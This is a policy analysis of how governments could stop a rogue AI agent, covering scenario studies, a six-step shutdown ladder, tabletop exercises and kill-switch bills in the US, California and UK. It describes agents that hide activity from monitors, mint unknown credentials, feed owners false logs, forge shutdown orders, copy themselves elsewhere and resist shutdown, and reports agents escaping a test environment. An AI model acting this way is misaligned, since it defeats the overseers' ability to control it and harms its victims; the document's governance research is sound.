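The Commerce Department's letter took Anthropic's models offline because Anthropic still controlled them. Governments have little experience with the harder problem of an AI agent that its developer can't switch off. The nearest public case came in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that one of its agents had escaped containment during a security test. President Trump's top technology adviser was monitoring the situation, according to Reuters (2026). But the agent belonged to OpenAI, which reported the escape itself. Researchers who study cases in which no company can or will act have had to use hypothetical incidents.

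### How a scenario study works

A scenario study starts with a hypothetical incident, such as an agent that breaks into hospital networks from a rented server. Researchers work through the legal and technical problems stage by stage, asking who would notice, who could give an order, who could carry it out and what might go wrong. Nuclear engineers similarly assume that a coolant pipe has burst and check whether the reactor's safety systems would cope.

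*AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), an early scenario study of AI, examined whether the US government could detect and respond to three threats: an AI system that escapes human control, a foreign actor that steals a powerful model, and users who get around a public model's safeguards to make biological weapons. The method came from fields such as counterterrorism and pandemic planning, where experts prepare for threats without knowing what form they will take or when they will come.

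A scenario study can expose a legal gap with a single plausible agent that nobody has the power to stop. The method is much worse at showing how likely such an incident is, because the researchers choose the facts, such as whether the data center's manager answers the phone, and a different choice can reverse the result. Likelihood is also hard to estimate because, while nuclear engineers have decades of records on how pipes fail, nobody has comparable records of agents that evaded both their developers and the companies hosting them.

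### The six steps

The most detailed study of this kind is the Brown University white paper of October 2026. Colgan and colleagues focus on "loss of control", which they define, following the research organization RAND, as a failure of human oversight over an autonomous, general-purpose AI that could lead to catastrophe. They exclude misuse by a person and ordinary malfunctions, because officials can order the owner to act in those cases. They consider only American authorities and the data centers where models are in use. Running a model takes far less computing than training one, so an agent could run in many more buildings than could have trained it, and those buildings are smaller and harder to spot.

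They arrange the possible responses as a ladder that starts with monitoring and ends with cutting the grid connection.

| Step | Who acts | Why it might fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Detect and monitor | Developer, deployer | The agent hides what it is doing, or nobody is watching closely enough |
| 2. Voluntarily disconnect it from the network or revoke its credentials | Developer, cloud firm | The agent has accounts or credentials that no human knows about |
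| 3. Shut down the model | Developer | Copies are already running on computers the developer doesn't control |
| 4. Shut down the facility | Data center operator | The operator is unwilling, unreachable or compromised; a court order could overcome a refusal, but takes time |
| 5. Force a network disconnection | Transit providers, internet exchanges, colocation operator | Officials must reach many private companies and can't afford to miss a path; the legal powers are untested or poorly suited |
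| 6. Disconnect the site from the grid | Utility, grid operator, government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the agent uses computers outside US jurisdiction |

Cutting the power comes last because it is the least precise and most expensive response. There is already some evidence of problems with the earliest responses. Colgan and colleagues point to signs that agents in tests may be able to get around monitoring, and to agents that have acquired accounts and credentials without their operators' knowledge. Failures of the later responses are mostly hypothetical for AI, although the data center industry's backup systems are well documented.

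The paper describes four ways the earlier steps could fail. The developer might refuse to act for commercial or legal reasons, or it might be unable to act. The agent might have turned the developer's own credentials and monitoring against it. The people involved might take too long to agree that they had lost control.

Colgan and colleagues argue that failures in the first five steps could share a cause, because a capable agent could bring them about by deceiving, persuading or coercing the people in charge. Multiplying the separate probabilities would therefore badly underestimate the risk that all five fail, since an agent acting to keep itself running would try to make them fail together. If each step had a one in ten chance of failing, for example, multiplying would give one in 100,000, which would be correct only if the failures were unrelated.

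This argument is sound, but it requires a very capable agent. The white paper's case for cutting the power involves a "moderately capable" agent, which might well fool its owner without also compromising the data center's operator and every carrier.

### A commercial agent in a colocation data center

In the paper's main example, a developer licenses a leading closed model to a mid-sized firm. The firm trains the model further for commercial cyber operations and runs it on leased capacity in a colocation data center. The license restricts what the firm may build and sell but gives the developer no control over the finished agent or the servers it runs on.

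Over several weeks, the agent gains unauthorized access to a few hundred organizations, including utilities and hospital systems. It keeps creating credentials for itself under the firm's verified billing account, so nobody has a complete list of what it can reach. It begins extracting payments disguised as consulting fees, and it adapts faster than the defenders can. The firm sees nothing wrong because the agent feeds it false logs.

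The early steps on the ladder therefore fail even if everyone behaves as usual. The firm's monitoring depends on the logs. Nobody can revoke credentials that aren't on any list. The developer could terminate the license, but that wouldn't switch off any servers. The data center's operator has rented space to a paying customer and has no reason to check what the customer's computers are doing.

Once someone outside works out what is happening, the data center operator can help most. It normally supplies both grid and backup power, so it could cut both to one customer's racks and leave the other tenants running. A utility can cut only the grid supply, and only to the whole building. The operator might hesitate if the customer denied the accusation and threatened to sue, but a court order would protect it.

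The case for an order would be strong, because the agent has broken into hospitals and taken money. Victims could sue and prosecutors could seek a warrant for the servers, but assembling the evidence would take time. The firm's logs are false, so investigators would have to use records from many companies to trace break-ins at several hundred organizations to one customer in one building.

Emergency powers over the grid fit this case less well. The victims include utilities, but an agent that uses its access only to collect payments isn't threatening the grid's critical equipment. The agent might also have broken into the utility that officials would ask to disconnect the data center, in which case they could not safely send the request by email.

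### Five ways an order to cut power could fail

Colgan and colleagues identify five ways an order to cut the power could fail. These include difficulty finding the agent, on-site backup power, and several legal and institutional uncertainties.

An order to stop an agent has to name a building. The developer, the deployer or a cloud firm may know where the agent is running, or nobody may know. A moderately capable agent might also need so little computing power that it would not stand out from ordinary business customers.

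Backup power is the best-documented problem. Colgan and colleagues cite two recent events in which backup power kept data centers running, but in neither case had a government ordered the operators to stop. An operator that wanted to cooperate could turn off its own generators.

The legal and institutional uncertainties are about who may order a disconnection and who must obey. Heatmap's *Why Electricity Law Would Make It Very Hard to Unplug a Rogue* (2026), a news account of the white paper, says the problem is primarily legal and that grid rules don't provide for urgently disconnecting an industrial site. That is slightly overstated, because utilities already disconnect customers suddenly over dangerous wiring, and grid operators order cuts when electricity is short. The rules do lack any provision for a site that is electrically safe but whose computers are hurting people far away.

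Colgan and colleagues conclude that if private firms won't act voluntarily, "the realistic route to a shutdown runs through the courts". They call cutting grid power a weak backstop at best. Heatmap adds that a court order might take so long that the agent could copy itself elsewhere first.

The possibility that an agent will re-establish itself on other computers limits every step on the ladder. In a footnote, Colgan and colleagues say their scenarios involve agents that can't do this quickly, but that some agents seem able to move rapidly to almost any device. They accept that cutting the power is unlikely to work if an agent can move faster than people can detect it and issue an order.

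Cutting grid power would therefore help only in a quite narrow set of cases. The agent has to be capable enough, or its owners careless enough, for the earlier steps to fail. It also has to be unable to move, and its building has to have little or no backup power, or an operator willing to turn the backup off. The white paper describes the target as a middle range of moderately dangerous systems on identifiable hardware. It doesn't estimate how many real systems fall in that range, and nobody else appears to have either. The range will probably shrink as agents get better at acquiring accounts and computing resources.

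### Choosing what to switch off

Two weeks after the Brown paper, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *AI Kill Switches*, in which they consider what there is to switch off. They compare an AI kill switch to the emergency shutdown systems of refineries and chemical plants, which automatically halt a process when conditions become hazardous. A refinery's system works well partly because engineers know in advance which valves to close. But an AI agent uses equipment and services belonging to several companies, and any of these might be the right one to stop.

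They describe several "intervention levels", which run from the chips and buildings an AI system needs to the software and communications that let it act online. Each level has one or more "intervention owners", the organizations with the technical control to carry out a shutdown. An intervention owner may be neither the developer nor the owner of the technology. In the Brown illustration, for example, the firm owns the agent but the colocation operator controls the power to its servers.

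Every level has narrow and broad options. A network company could temporarily block one internet address or cut the connections between many addresses. A data center could disconnect one chip or the whole building. The broader the action, the more it disrupts people who have nothing to do with the incident.

The right choice also depends on what has gone wrong. If a criminal is misusing a commercial model, it may be enough to block the criminal's internet address, their access to the model's interface, or the software through which the model uses tools. An agent that has escaped without its deployer's knowledge may require several broader measures at once, and more coordination between the companies that can carry them out.

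Anyone issuing a shutdown order would have to work out where the incident is coming from, which action or combination of actions would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that action and how to contact them, and how to check that it worked.

In the Brown illustration, the disruption is fairly easy to judge, because cutting power to one customer's racks would affect nobody else in the building. It is harder to tell whether the shutdown worked. The agent might have stopped, or it might be using one of its stolen accounts from somewhere else, and the deployer's logs are worthless. Officials would have to watch the victims' networks for days, and even then an agent that had gone quiet would look much like one that had stopped.

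The CSET analysis is a short guide for policymakers and doesn't trace how the law would apply to an incident. It is most useful as a correction to the ladder, which implies that officials would work down it one step at a time. They could ask the operator to cut power to the racks while the victims shut off the agent's accounts and carriers blocked its addresses, which would leave the agent less time to move.

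### Deciding that an emergency exists

Both studies assume that somebody has already decided to stop the agent. That decision is a main concern of *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), the RAND report from which the Brown paper took its definition. The report found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. Developers' safety policies differed on how to escalate a problem, and governments and companies lacked a shared understanding of which warning signs mattered.

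Detection relied mostly on developers testing their models before release and monitoring them afterwards, with limited checking by outsiders. Somani and colleagues warned that models may behave differently in tests than in use. Openly available models are even harder to monitor because people can modify and run them with little oversight. Somani and colleagues also doubted that ordinary cybersecurity tools such as firewalls would be enough. Containment might fail altogether if an AI system gained control of significant resources before anyone noticed.

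Its recommendations are mostly about preparation. It calls for developers to write clear escalation procedures, hold regular training exercises and prepare fast, flexible containment measures. It also calls for governments to consider mandatory incident reports, protect whistleblowers at AI companies and track computing resources. California's and New York's reporting laws depend on the developer knowing about the incident, and the developer in the Brown illustration wouldn't know.

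Choosing a threshold that would trigger action in time is difficult. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) defines an AI catastrophe as an event that could be expected to kill at least dozens of people or do billions of dollars in damage. This matches the most severe tier of China's plan for natural disasters and the definition of catastrophic risk in California's law. The definition makes sense for deciding which dangers developers must plan for, but it would be too high a threshold for action, because an agent that had broken into hundreds of organizations might not have killed anyone by the time it most needed stopping.

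Graded scales avoid this problem. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts loss of control into degrees by severity and persistence. Gruetzemacher (2026) proposes a framework of severity classes with responses ranging from isolating particular systems to shutting down critical infrastructure. Such a scale lets a company or regulator act early on weak evidence, provided the early measures do little harm and can be reversed. Suspending one customer's account for an hour does little harm if the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Switching off a data center could be very expensive and might endanger people who depend on its other customers.

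Nobody in the United States has officially adopted such a scale. CNAS (2025), a national security think tank, listed incident response among three capacities the federal government needs for managing AI risk, and found that the administration's AI Action Plan left open questions about who has the authority to act. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, still found it unclear who would operate a kill switch, what it would shut off and when using it would be justified.

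The studies agree that officials would probably learn of the problem late, that they would need private companies to carry out a shutdown, and that someone has to settle the procedure beforehand. Their agreement carries less weight because they draw on the same small body of writing about loss of control and had no real case to examine. But even in the San Francisco blackout, when the company cooperated and anyone could see the cars, the city spent hours on the phone trying to get them moved.

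### Exercises with officials

Exercises are somewhat closer to evidence because real people make the decisions. RAND has used a format called "The Day After" since the 1990s, first for crises involving nuclear weapons and then for cyberattacks. Players respond to a crisis set in the future, then return to the present and discuss what governments should do now to prevent it or prepare for it.

*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency. The players formed a mock version of the National Security Council's Principals Committee, the cabinet-level officials who advise the president in a crisis, and had to recommend a US government response. Such a committee has to work out who or what is responsible before it can choose well. An attack by a foreign government might call for diplomacy or retaliation, but if an agent that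 nobody controls is to blame, the committee needs the addresses of the relevant buildings and the phone numbers of the people who run them.

*Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes three more exercises, in Germany, the Netherlands and France. RAND Europe developed them with the UK AI Security Institute and the Canadian research institute Mila. In each session, 15 to 20 senior officials played cabinet members in a simulated crisis involving AI. The sessions were meant to help officials engage with the risks in a practical way, so they were as much training as research.

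The players were the right people for testing how governments decide, but they only discussed what to do while playing cabinet members. Nobody had to find a server or persuade a colocation operator to turn off a customer's equipment. The Brown paper similarly argues that current policy proposals concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

A better test would include the companies that run the infrastructure. The electricity industry already does this in GridEx, an exercise NERC has run every two years since 2011. Utilities practice responding to simulated cyber and physical attacks, often with the staff and procedures they would use in a real one. An AI equivalent might present a cloud firm, a colocation operator and a carrier with an imaginary rogue agent and measure how long they took to find it, agree that it was dangerous and cut it off.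 The drill wouldn't need to switch off anything important. No government or company appears to have published results from such a drill.

### Whether officials would wait for the law

The white paper claims that officials couldn't swiftly cut an agent's power "within the law". Even if that is true, it may not matter in practice, because presidents and agencies often read emergency powers broadly and act before courts can object.

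Colgan and colleagues partly accept the point. They chose a less extreme scenario because officials might quickly disregard legal and organizational obstacles in a "civilizational emergency". But American officials have recently acted in circumstances far short of that. The companies that received the Energy Department's coal plant orders and the Commerce Department's letter about Anthropic's models obeyed long before a court could rule.

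The government's emergency powers over electricity are also expanding. Ari Peskoe, director of Harvard's Electricity Law Initiative, said in Spotlight PA (2026) that the Energy Department had generally used its emergency orders to let power plants run as much as they could without the usual pollution limits. That changed with the 2026 orders on data centers' backup generators. In August, President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment in the high-voltage grid and linked the danger to rising demand from AI, according to RAND's *Supply Chain Vulnerabilities May Worsen Critical Electrical Equipment Bottlenecks*.

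President Truman's seizure of the steel mills shows how far a president can get without a law. In April 1952, during the Korean War, he ordered the government to take over most of the country's mills to prevent a strike. No statute authorized the order, but the companies obeyed under protest and sued. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman eight weeks later. A rogue agent would probably have escaped or been stopped well before then.

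So the legal obstacle is weaker in practice than the white paper suggests. A determined administration could probably find a utility willing to disconnect a building on a signed order, especially if hospitals were under attack. Some delay is still likely while the utility's lawyers consider the risk of lawsuits, particularly after the Energy Department's defeat over the Michigan coal plant.

A broad reading of the law does much less about the other failure modes. It doesn't help officials identify which building to disconnect, and the Energy Department's orders on backup generators keep the computers running. In the two cases where the government quickly got what it wanted, the company involved knew what it had to do and could do it. The same would be true of an emergency order to the data center's operator, who can cut power to the agent's servers and keep the backup power off. If officials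 are going to stretch the law, an order to the operator is a better use of it than an order to the utility.

Improvisation also has drawbacks even when it works. A utility or data center operator that has never received an order to help stop an AI agent has to check that the order is genuine, and an agent that can deceive its owner might be able to forge one. If officials settled in advance who may issue these orders and how companies can confirm them, checking would be faster and forgeries would be easier to spot.

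## Draft laws that would create an AI kill switch

In 2026 lawmakers in Washington, California and London proposed deciding in advance who may order a dangerous AI system to stop. None of their proposals had become law by early December. The American proposals mostly deal with developers and differ on whether officials could order a shutdown. The British one would put shutdown equipment in data centers and let a minister order a shutdown.

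The table compares these proposals with SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024.

| Proposal and status | Who decides | Who carries it out | What stops | Trigger | Appeal | Duty on owners of power, networks or data centers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (US House, introduced) | Secretary of Homeland Security | The company that runs the model | A model, one of its abilities or a user's access | Deaths, large losses, resisting shutdown or pursuing an unintended goal | To the department, then a federal appeals court; the order stays in force | Probably cloud firms that sell access to large models; nobody else |
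| AI Emergency Button Act (US Senate, fast passage blocked) | Developer | Developer | An advanced model | The developer's judgment | Not needed, since no official gives an order | None apparent |
| Stop Rogue AI Act (US House, introduced) | Whoever runs the network | The same | Rogue agents on that network | Left to federal standards | Not needed | Guidance for their own networks |
| SB 1047 (California, vetoed in 2024) | Developer | Developer or operator of a large computing cluster | Training and use of a model; a customer's computing | Conditions in the developer's safety plan | Not needed | Operators of large computing clusters |
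| California proposal of November 2026 (not yet law) | State officials, if the developer can't or won't act | Developer | A model, its agents or its training | Compelling evidence of imminent catastrophe or serious risk of losing control | Courts; the order stays in force unless a judge pauses it | Indirect, through plans that developers coordinate with cloud firms |
| UK amendment (no government backing) | Secretary of State | Data center operator | A data center or an AI system in it | Catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security | High Court | Data center operators |

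### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* in the U.S. House on July 23, 2026. It would give Homeland Security, acting through its cybersecurity agency CISA, power over the companies that run the largest AI models. The bill applies to models developed with more than $100 million worth of computing at market prices. It would cover companies that offer such a model to others through a hosted service or something similar and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. Homeland Security would update these definitions annually.

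OpenAI and Anthropic would clearly meet this test. A cloud firm that sells access to their models probably would too, if it earned enough from them, because the bill also covers companies that operate a system incorporating a large model. A carrier, a utility or a landlord that only rents out space wouldn't, nor would an insurer that uses an agent to settle claims. A robotaxi company is harder to classify because its riders buy trips rather than access to the driving system.

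The companies would have to be able to stop a model from answering requests, cut off its users, suspend particular accounts and shut the model down. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Ted Lieu's office, also lists throttling, or slowing a model, as a requirement. But the bill itself only directs Homeland Security to consider requiring throttling and other milder measures, such as disabling one of a model's abilities or moving customers to an earlier version.

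The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an emergency order after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. Covered incidents include unintended conduct by a model that kills at least 10 people or does $100 million in damage. They also include cases where a model sabotages an instruction to shut down, hides its actions from monitoring, or pursues a goal that its developer or operator didn't intend.

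A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and records, notify users and confirm that it had complied. Homeland Security would verify compliance through audits or on-site inspections, and could subpoena documents and testimony. The bill would therefore let the federal government audit the largest models as well as stop them.

The company would have 48 hours to ask the department to reconsider, but the order would stay in force. No answer within five days would count as a refusal. The company could also ask the D.C. Circuit, the court that ruled against the Energy Department over the Michigan coal plant, to review the order. Homeland Security could fine the company up to $20 million a day for defying an order, but only after offering it a hearing. The department could ask the Attorney General to go to court sooner.

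These procedures would give a developer more protection than Anthropic had under the Commerce Department's June order. But in an emergency, the Secretary might learn of an incident too late for an order to help, because companies would have 15 days to report it. The Secretary also couldn't act on a credible warning before an incident occurred.

The bill excludes incidents during "structured testing". In July 2026, OpenAI's experimental models escaped their test environment and broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Supporters of kill switches often cite this incident, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that the exclusion covers it. Homeland Security could reply that the test stopped being structured once the models got out.

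The bill doesn't appear to have advanced since its introduction. It will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first, which is very unlikely. If it lapses, its sponsors could reintroduce it.

### Federal bills without a government order

Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wants any company that sells an advanced AI model in the United States to have a kill switch, but would let the company decide when to use it. On September 16, 2026, he asked the Senate to pass his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a shortcut that any senator can block. Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, objected, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul instead proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligent AI, which Kennedy rejected because another study could delay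 action. The Senate can still take up the bill in the ordinary way, but like the House bill, it will lapse in January.

Kennedy's approach avoids giving officials a power they might abuse. It would help if a developer had never built a reliable way to stop its own model, but it would add little for a company like Anthropic, which took two models offline within hours in June. It would do nothing about a developer that refused to act.

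The Stop Rogue AI Act would direct the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency, to write standards and guidance on AI agents, according to Axios' *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach* (2026). Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the bill on September 9. They want businesses and federal agencies to be able to find the agents on their own networks and stop the dangerous ones.

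According to *Gottheimer Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Stop Rogue AI Agents* (2026), from Josh Gottheimer's office, most organizations can't count their AI agents because employees can activate them and vendors can build them into other software. The Australian infrastructure managers whom Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues interviewed had the same trouble with unapproved AI tools. The bill relies on NIST guidance, which private companies are normally free to ignore, so it would give nobody the power to shut anything down. But it addresses detection, which the other bills largely take for granted, and a utility can't ask anyone to stop an agent it doesn't know is on its network.

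Congress shows little sign of going further soon. In late September, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that it was unclear whether senators could even introduce a joint safety bill before the November election. President Trump has rejected calls for new AI regulation.

### California's second attempt

SB 1047 would have required the developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully and promptly. A less noticed provision would have required operators of large computing clusters, such as cloud firms, to be able to shut down the computing resources of any customer using enough of them to train such a model.

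Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller models might be just as dangerous. The same day, he promised to work toward a more adaptable solution and asked a group of experts for help (Governor of California, 2024).

Newsom signed an executive order on September 18, 2026, after the Hugging Face breach. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, described it as reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed. The order didn't require anyone to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). It told two state agencies to consult experts and report by November 16 on whether California law should require one.

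The experts had to consider whether a kill switch was technically feasible and whether an "independent verification organization" could keep checking that it worked, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*. These organizations are outside assessors of AI systems, and California had created a framework for them earlier that month. The state has until May 2027 to publish the criteria for applicants, so no approved assessor will be able to test a kill switch for some time.

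Newsom's advisers included Gillian Hadfield, an AI governance scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under President Biden. Their report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, recommended letting state officials order a shutdown. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk of losing human control, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*. They would also have to choose the least restrictive measure that would work and lift the order once the danger had passed. The order would take effect at once, but a developer could ask a court to pause it.

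The state would step in only if the developer couldn't or wouldn't contain the danger. Developers would have to prepare for a shutdown by writing containment plans with their cloud providers, according to Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات*. The plans would cover stopping training and disabling agents, and independent organizations would regularly test whether a model could resist a shutdown or copy itself to other servers. Companies would have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of the current 15 days. This would give officials a better chance of acting in time than the House bill does.

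The reliability of the tests will depend on the auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* reports that Rif Saurous of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, told state senators that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the laboratories. The article suggests that state officials could assign auditors to companies instead of letting companies choose their own. Assigning auditors seems especially important for a kill switch, because a developer may never use it outside a test.

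A California order could have effects well beyond the state because the developer would carry it out with its own software, including on the many servers located elsewhere. The developer might argue in court that California was regulating business outside its borders, but the order would take effect before a judge could rule.

Newsom said on November 23 that his administration had drafted legislation, and he wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). On December 1 he said he would issue another executive order the following week so that agencies could start preparing for the new laws.

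That timetable looks optimistic, because the new Legislature does not take office until December 7. CalMatters' *Newsom plans executive order to fast-track AI safety laws* (2026) reported that any special session would more likely be up to the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra. Becerra has said he wants "real shutdown authority" in the law, so the idea should survive the change of governor. California officials have no such authority today.

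### The British amendment

In May 2026, two months before the House bill, the Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a kill switch as an amendment to the UK's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which already included new duties for data center operators. The amendment would let a minister shut down a data center, or an AI system in it, if the system posed a catastrophic risk to lives, essential services or national security. Eleven MPs supported it, including the former Conservative science minister George Freeman, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*.

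Data center operators would have to install shutdown equipment and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they would have to fix the problem and set up monitoring before reopening. The equipment that Texas requires at its largest new data centers suggests that such shutdowns are technically plausible, although a British operator would also have to cut off its backup power.

The government can probably already order a data center to close under the Civil Contingencies Act if the danger is great enough. The amendment would mainly improve preparation, since an operator that had rehearsed a shutdown would know which switches to use and who would give the order.

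Ministers would have to give operators as much notice as possible, so that operators could challenge an order in the High Court. This is fair to a business that could lose its customers, but it is risky because the operator may have to discuss the order with lawyers and staff, possibly on systems the agent can read, while the agent is still running.

Control AI, a group that campaigns for stricter regulation, backed the amendment. Its chief executive, Andrea Miotti, argued that Britain wasn't truly sovereign over AI if it couldn't "pull the plug" on a threat within its borders. The government didn't endorse the amendment, and it is unclear whether it came to a vote.

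### Triggers that are too broad or too narrow

Klaassen and Frazier complain that kill switch proposals leave unclear what would trigger action and who would have the authority to take it. This is a fair criticism of Kennedy's bill, under which each company would decide what counts as an emergency. It is less fair to the House bill, which names the official, the possible actions and the incidents that would justify them.

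The House bill's list is too broad. An agent that cheats on a coding task to get a better score is arguably pursuing a goal its developer didn't intend. An agent that changes one of its safety restrictions without permission also qualifies, even if no harm results. Newsom's office counted dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their test environments (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026), and minor cases of unintended behavior are surely much more common. A Secretary who wanted to act against a particular company could probably find an incident to cite.

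Supporters can reply that any order has to be proportionate to the incident, so a trivial incident would justify only a trivial measure. The D.C. Circuit could overturn an order that went too far, but a company whose main product was offline for weeks might lose its customers before the court ruled. This worry is plausible, since the Trump administration had already blacklisted Anthropic.

California's proposal sets a higher threshold for a shutdown, which makes abuse harder but could delay a justified one. A graded scale of responses would avoid both problems. The House bill already lists milder measures that such a scale could use, but it doesn't match them to particular incidents.

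### Services that rely on the model

Paul asked in the Senate whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. The House bill wouldn't require this, because few medical software companies train models that cost $100 million. But their software may use a model from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the software would stop working properly if Homeland Security ordered that model offline. A utility or hospital could lose a service because of an incident at an unrelated company.

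The House bill addresses this only in part. Homeland Security would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when it wrote the rules on what companies must be able to do. The bill doesn't repeat that duty for emergency orders, which must be proportionate to the "nature and immediacy" of the incident. A Secretary could read that as permission to ignore the harm a shutdown would do to hospitals. Users would get notice after the order, by which time the model might have stopped answering.

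A shutdown needn't leave customers with nothing, which is the best reply to this objection. The House bill suggests moving them to a backup system or an earlier version of the model, and most of Anthropic's customers had an earlier model available in June. This works if the earlier version doesn't have the same fault and the customer has tested its software with that version. Infrastructure owners would be wise to do that testing now, whether or not the bills pass, because a developer can withdraw a model without a government order.

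Shutting down a whole data center would be more disruptive than stopping a single AI system, because it would also cut off customers who had nothing to do with the AI. The British amendment would let the minister target either. An operator could stop one system and leave the rest running only if it had installed equipment that allowed this.

### The switch as a target

A kill switch would be useful to criminals and hostile governments as well as to officials. A critic named Marlin, quoted in Computer Weekly, warned that attackers might steal a developer's shutdown button, hold it for ransom or fake an order to use it.

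The House bill avoids the worst version of this problem by leaving the controls with the companies. Homeland Security would have no direct access to their servers, as Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act* explains, so nobody could shut down every major model by breaking into one government office. Developers can already cut off users and withdraw models, so attackers already have a target. Requiring companies to keep this ability would add little risk unless they built new remote controls for it.

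A forged order is the more serious danger, and the House bill has no procedure for checking that an order is genuine. CISA could verify orders to AI companies without new technology, using the method that SOP 303 already sets out for requests to shut off mobile service.

The British amendment poses a greater security risk because many data centers would have to install shutdown equipment they may not have now. Attackers who gained access to that equipment could take ordinary businesses offline. Operators could reduce the risk by keeping it off the internet, so that only someone on site could use it.

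### Copies outside the developer's reach

None of these proposals could stop a model whose weights people had already downloaded. Marlin argued that criminals can run open or foreign copies that no American order can reach, so a kill switch "controls providers, not crime". The House bill covers only developers that offer their model through a hosted service, so it wouldn't apply to one that only published its weights. A developer that did both could shut down its own service but not other people's copies. According to Al Bayan, the California report concedes that models already running on independent servers would be hard to disable.

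A kill switch is still worth having despite this limit. OpenAI owned and controlled the models that broke into Hugging Face, and Anthropic controlled the two that the Commerce Department ordered it to restrict. A dangerous hosted model may reach far more people in a day than a criminal's private copy, and its developer can stop it. California's plan to test whether models can copy themselves to other servers would also help keep more of them where a kill switch can stop them.

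Stopping an agent also doesn't undo what it has done. It may have left stolen passwords or hidden access in its victims' networks, and Marlin argued that a switch should cover everything the agent can access. One switch could hardly do that, since the victims' networks belong to many companies. But the House bill would require the developer to preserve its records of what the model did, which should help those companies find the damage.

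### Whether a mandate would make companies safer

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, thinks the House bill is more likely to cause new problems than to stop an attack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he called it "very unlikely" that the government could use such a law quickly enough to deal with a cyber intrusion. He also warned of "a sort of false baseline of safety", in which companies would do what the law required and stop competing to be safer. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 over a similar worry.

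Thierer is probably right about speed, given the bill's 15-day reporting period. Reason's suggestion that the bill may be a knee-jerk reaction to one incident is weaker, because the posted text has a drafting date of July 13, 2026, a week or more before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach.

The risk of a false baseline depends on how officials check compliance. Companies could easily meet a rule that required only that a switch exist. The independent, repeated tests that California's report recommends would be harder to pass, and could measure how long a shutdown takes and check whether a model tries to avoid it. The House bill leaves the method of checking to Homeland Security, which has no experience of testing AI models for this and would have only 90 days to write its first rules.

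### Who decides and how it is done

Colgan and colleagues criticize policy proposals for neglecting how to carry out a shutdown, and the criticism largely applies to the House bill. The bill does not mention data centers, electricity or telecommunications carriers. CISA would publish standards on how to shut down a model, but companies would not have to follow them. The bill also would not create a list of whom to call at each cloud firm and carrier.

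In the white paper's main example, a mid-sized firm built an agent from a licensed model and ran it on rented racks. The firm earns too little to fall under the House bill. The model's developer does fall under it but has no control over the firm's servers, so an order from Homeland Security to the developer would not affect the agent.

California's proposal would work slightly better if the firm rented its computers from a cloud company, because that company might have helped the developer plan for a shutdown. Such a plan probably wouldn't exist if the firm kept its own servers in a colocation building. SB 1047's duty on computing clusters wouldn't have helped much either, since it applied to customers with enough computing to train a large model.

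The British amendment fits this case best. The minister could send the order to the building's operator, who would have practiced using the switch. But someone would first have to find the building, and the amendment would be little use against an agent that had already moved abroad.

However, shutting down a data center is a clumsy way to stop a commercial model that runs in dozens of buildings at once. The developer could withdraw it everywhere with a software command, as Anthropic did in June. To cover both cases, a law would have to put duties on both developers and data center operators, and SB 1047 came closest to doing that.

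## Rules that give one body authority over many owners

Most of the kill switch bills put duties on one kind of company, either the developer or the data center operator. Some existing laws instead give one authority power over many kinds of owner. Australia does this for critical infrastructure, the European Union for the technology suppliers of banks and insurers, and Texas, more narrowly, for large electricity users on its grid. Lawmakers didn't write these laws with AI models in mind, but several AI proposals resemble them.

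### Australia's Security of Critical Infrastructure Act

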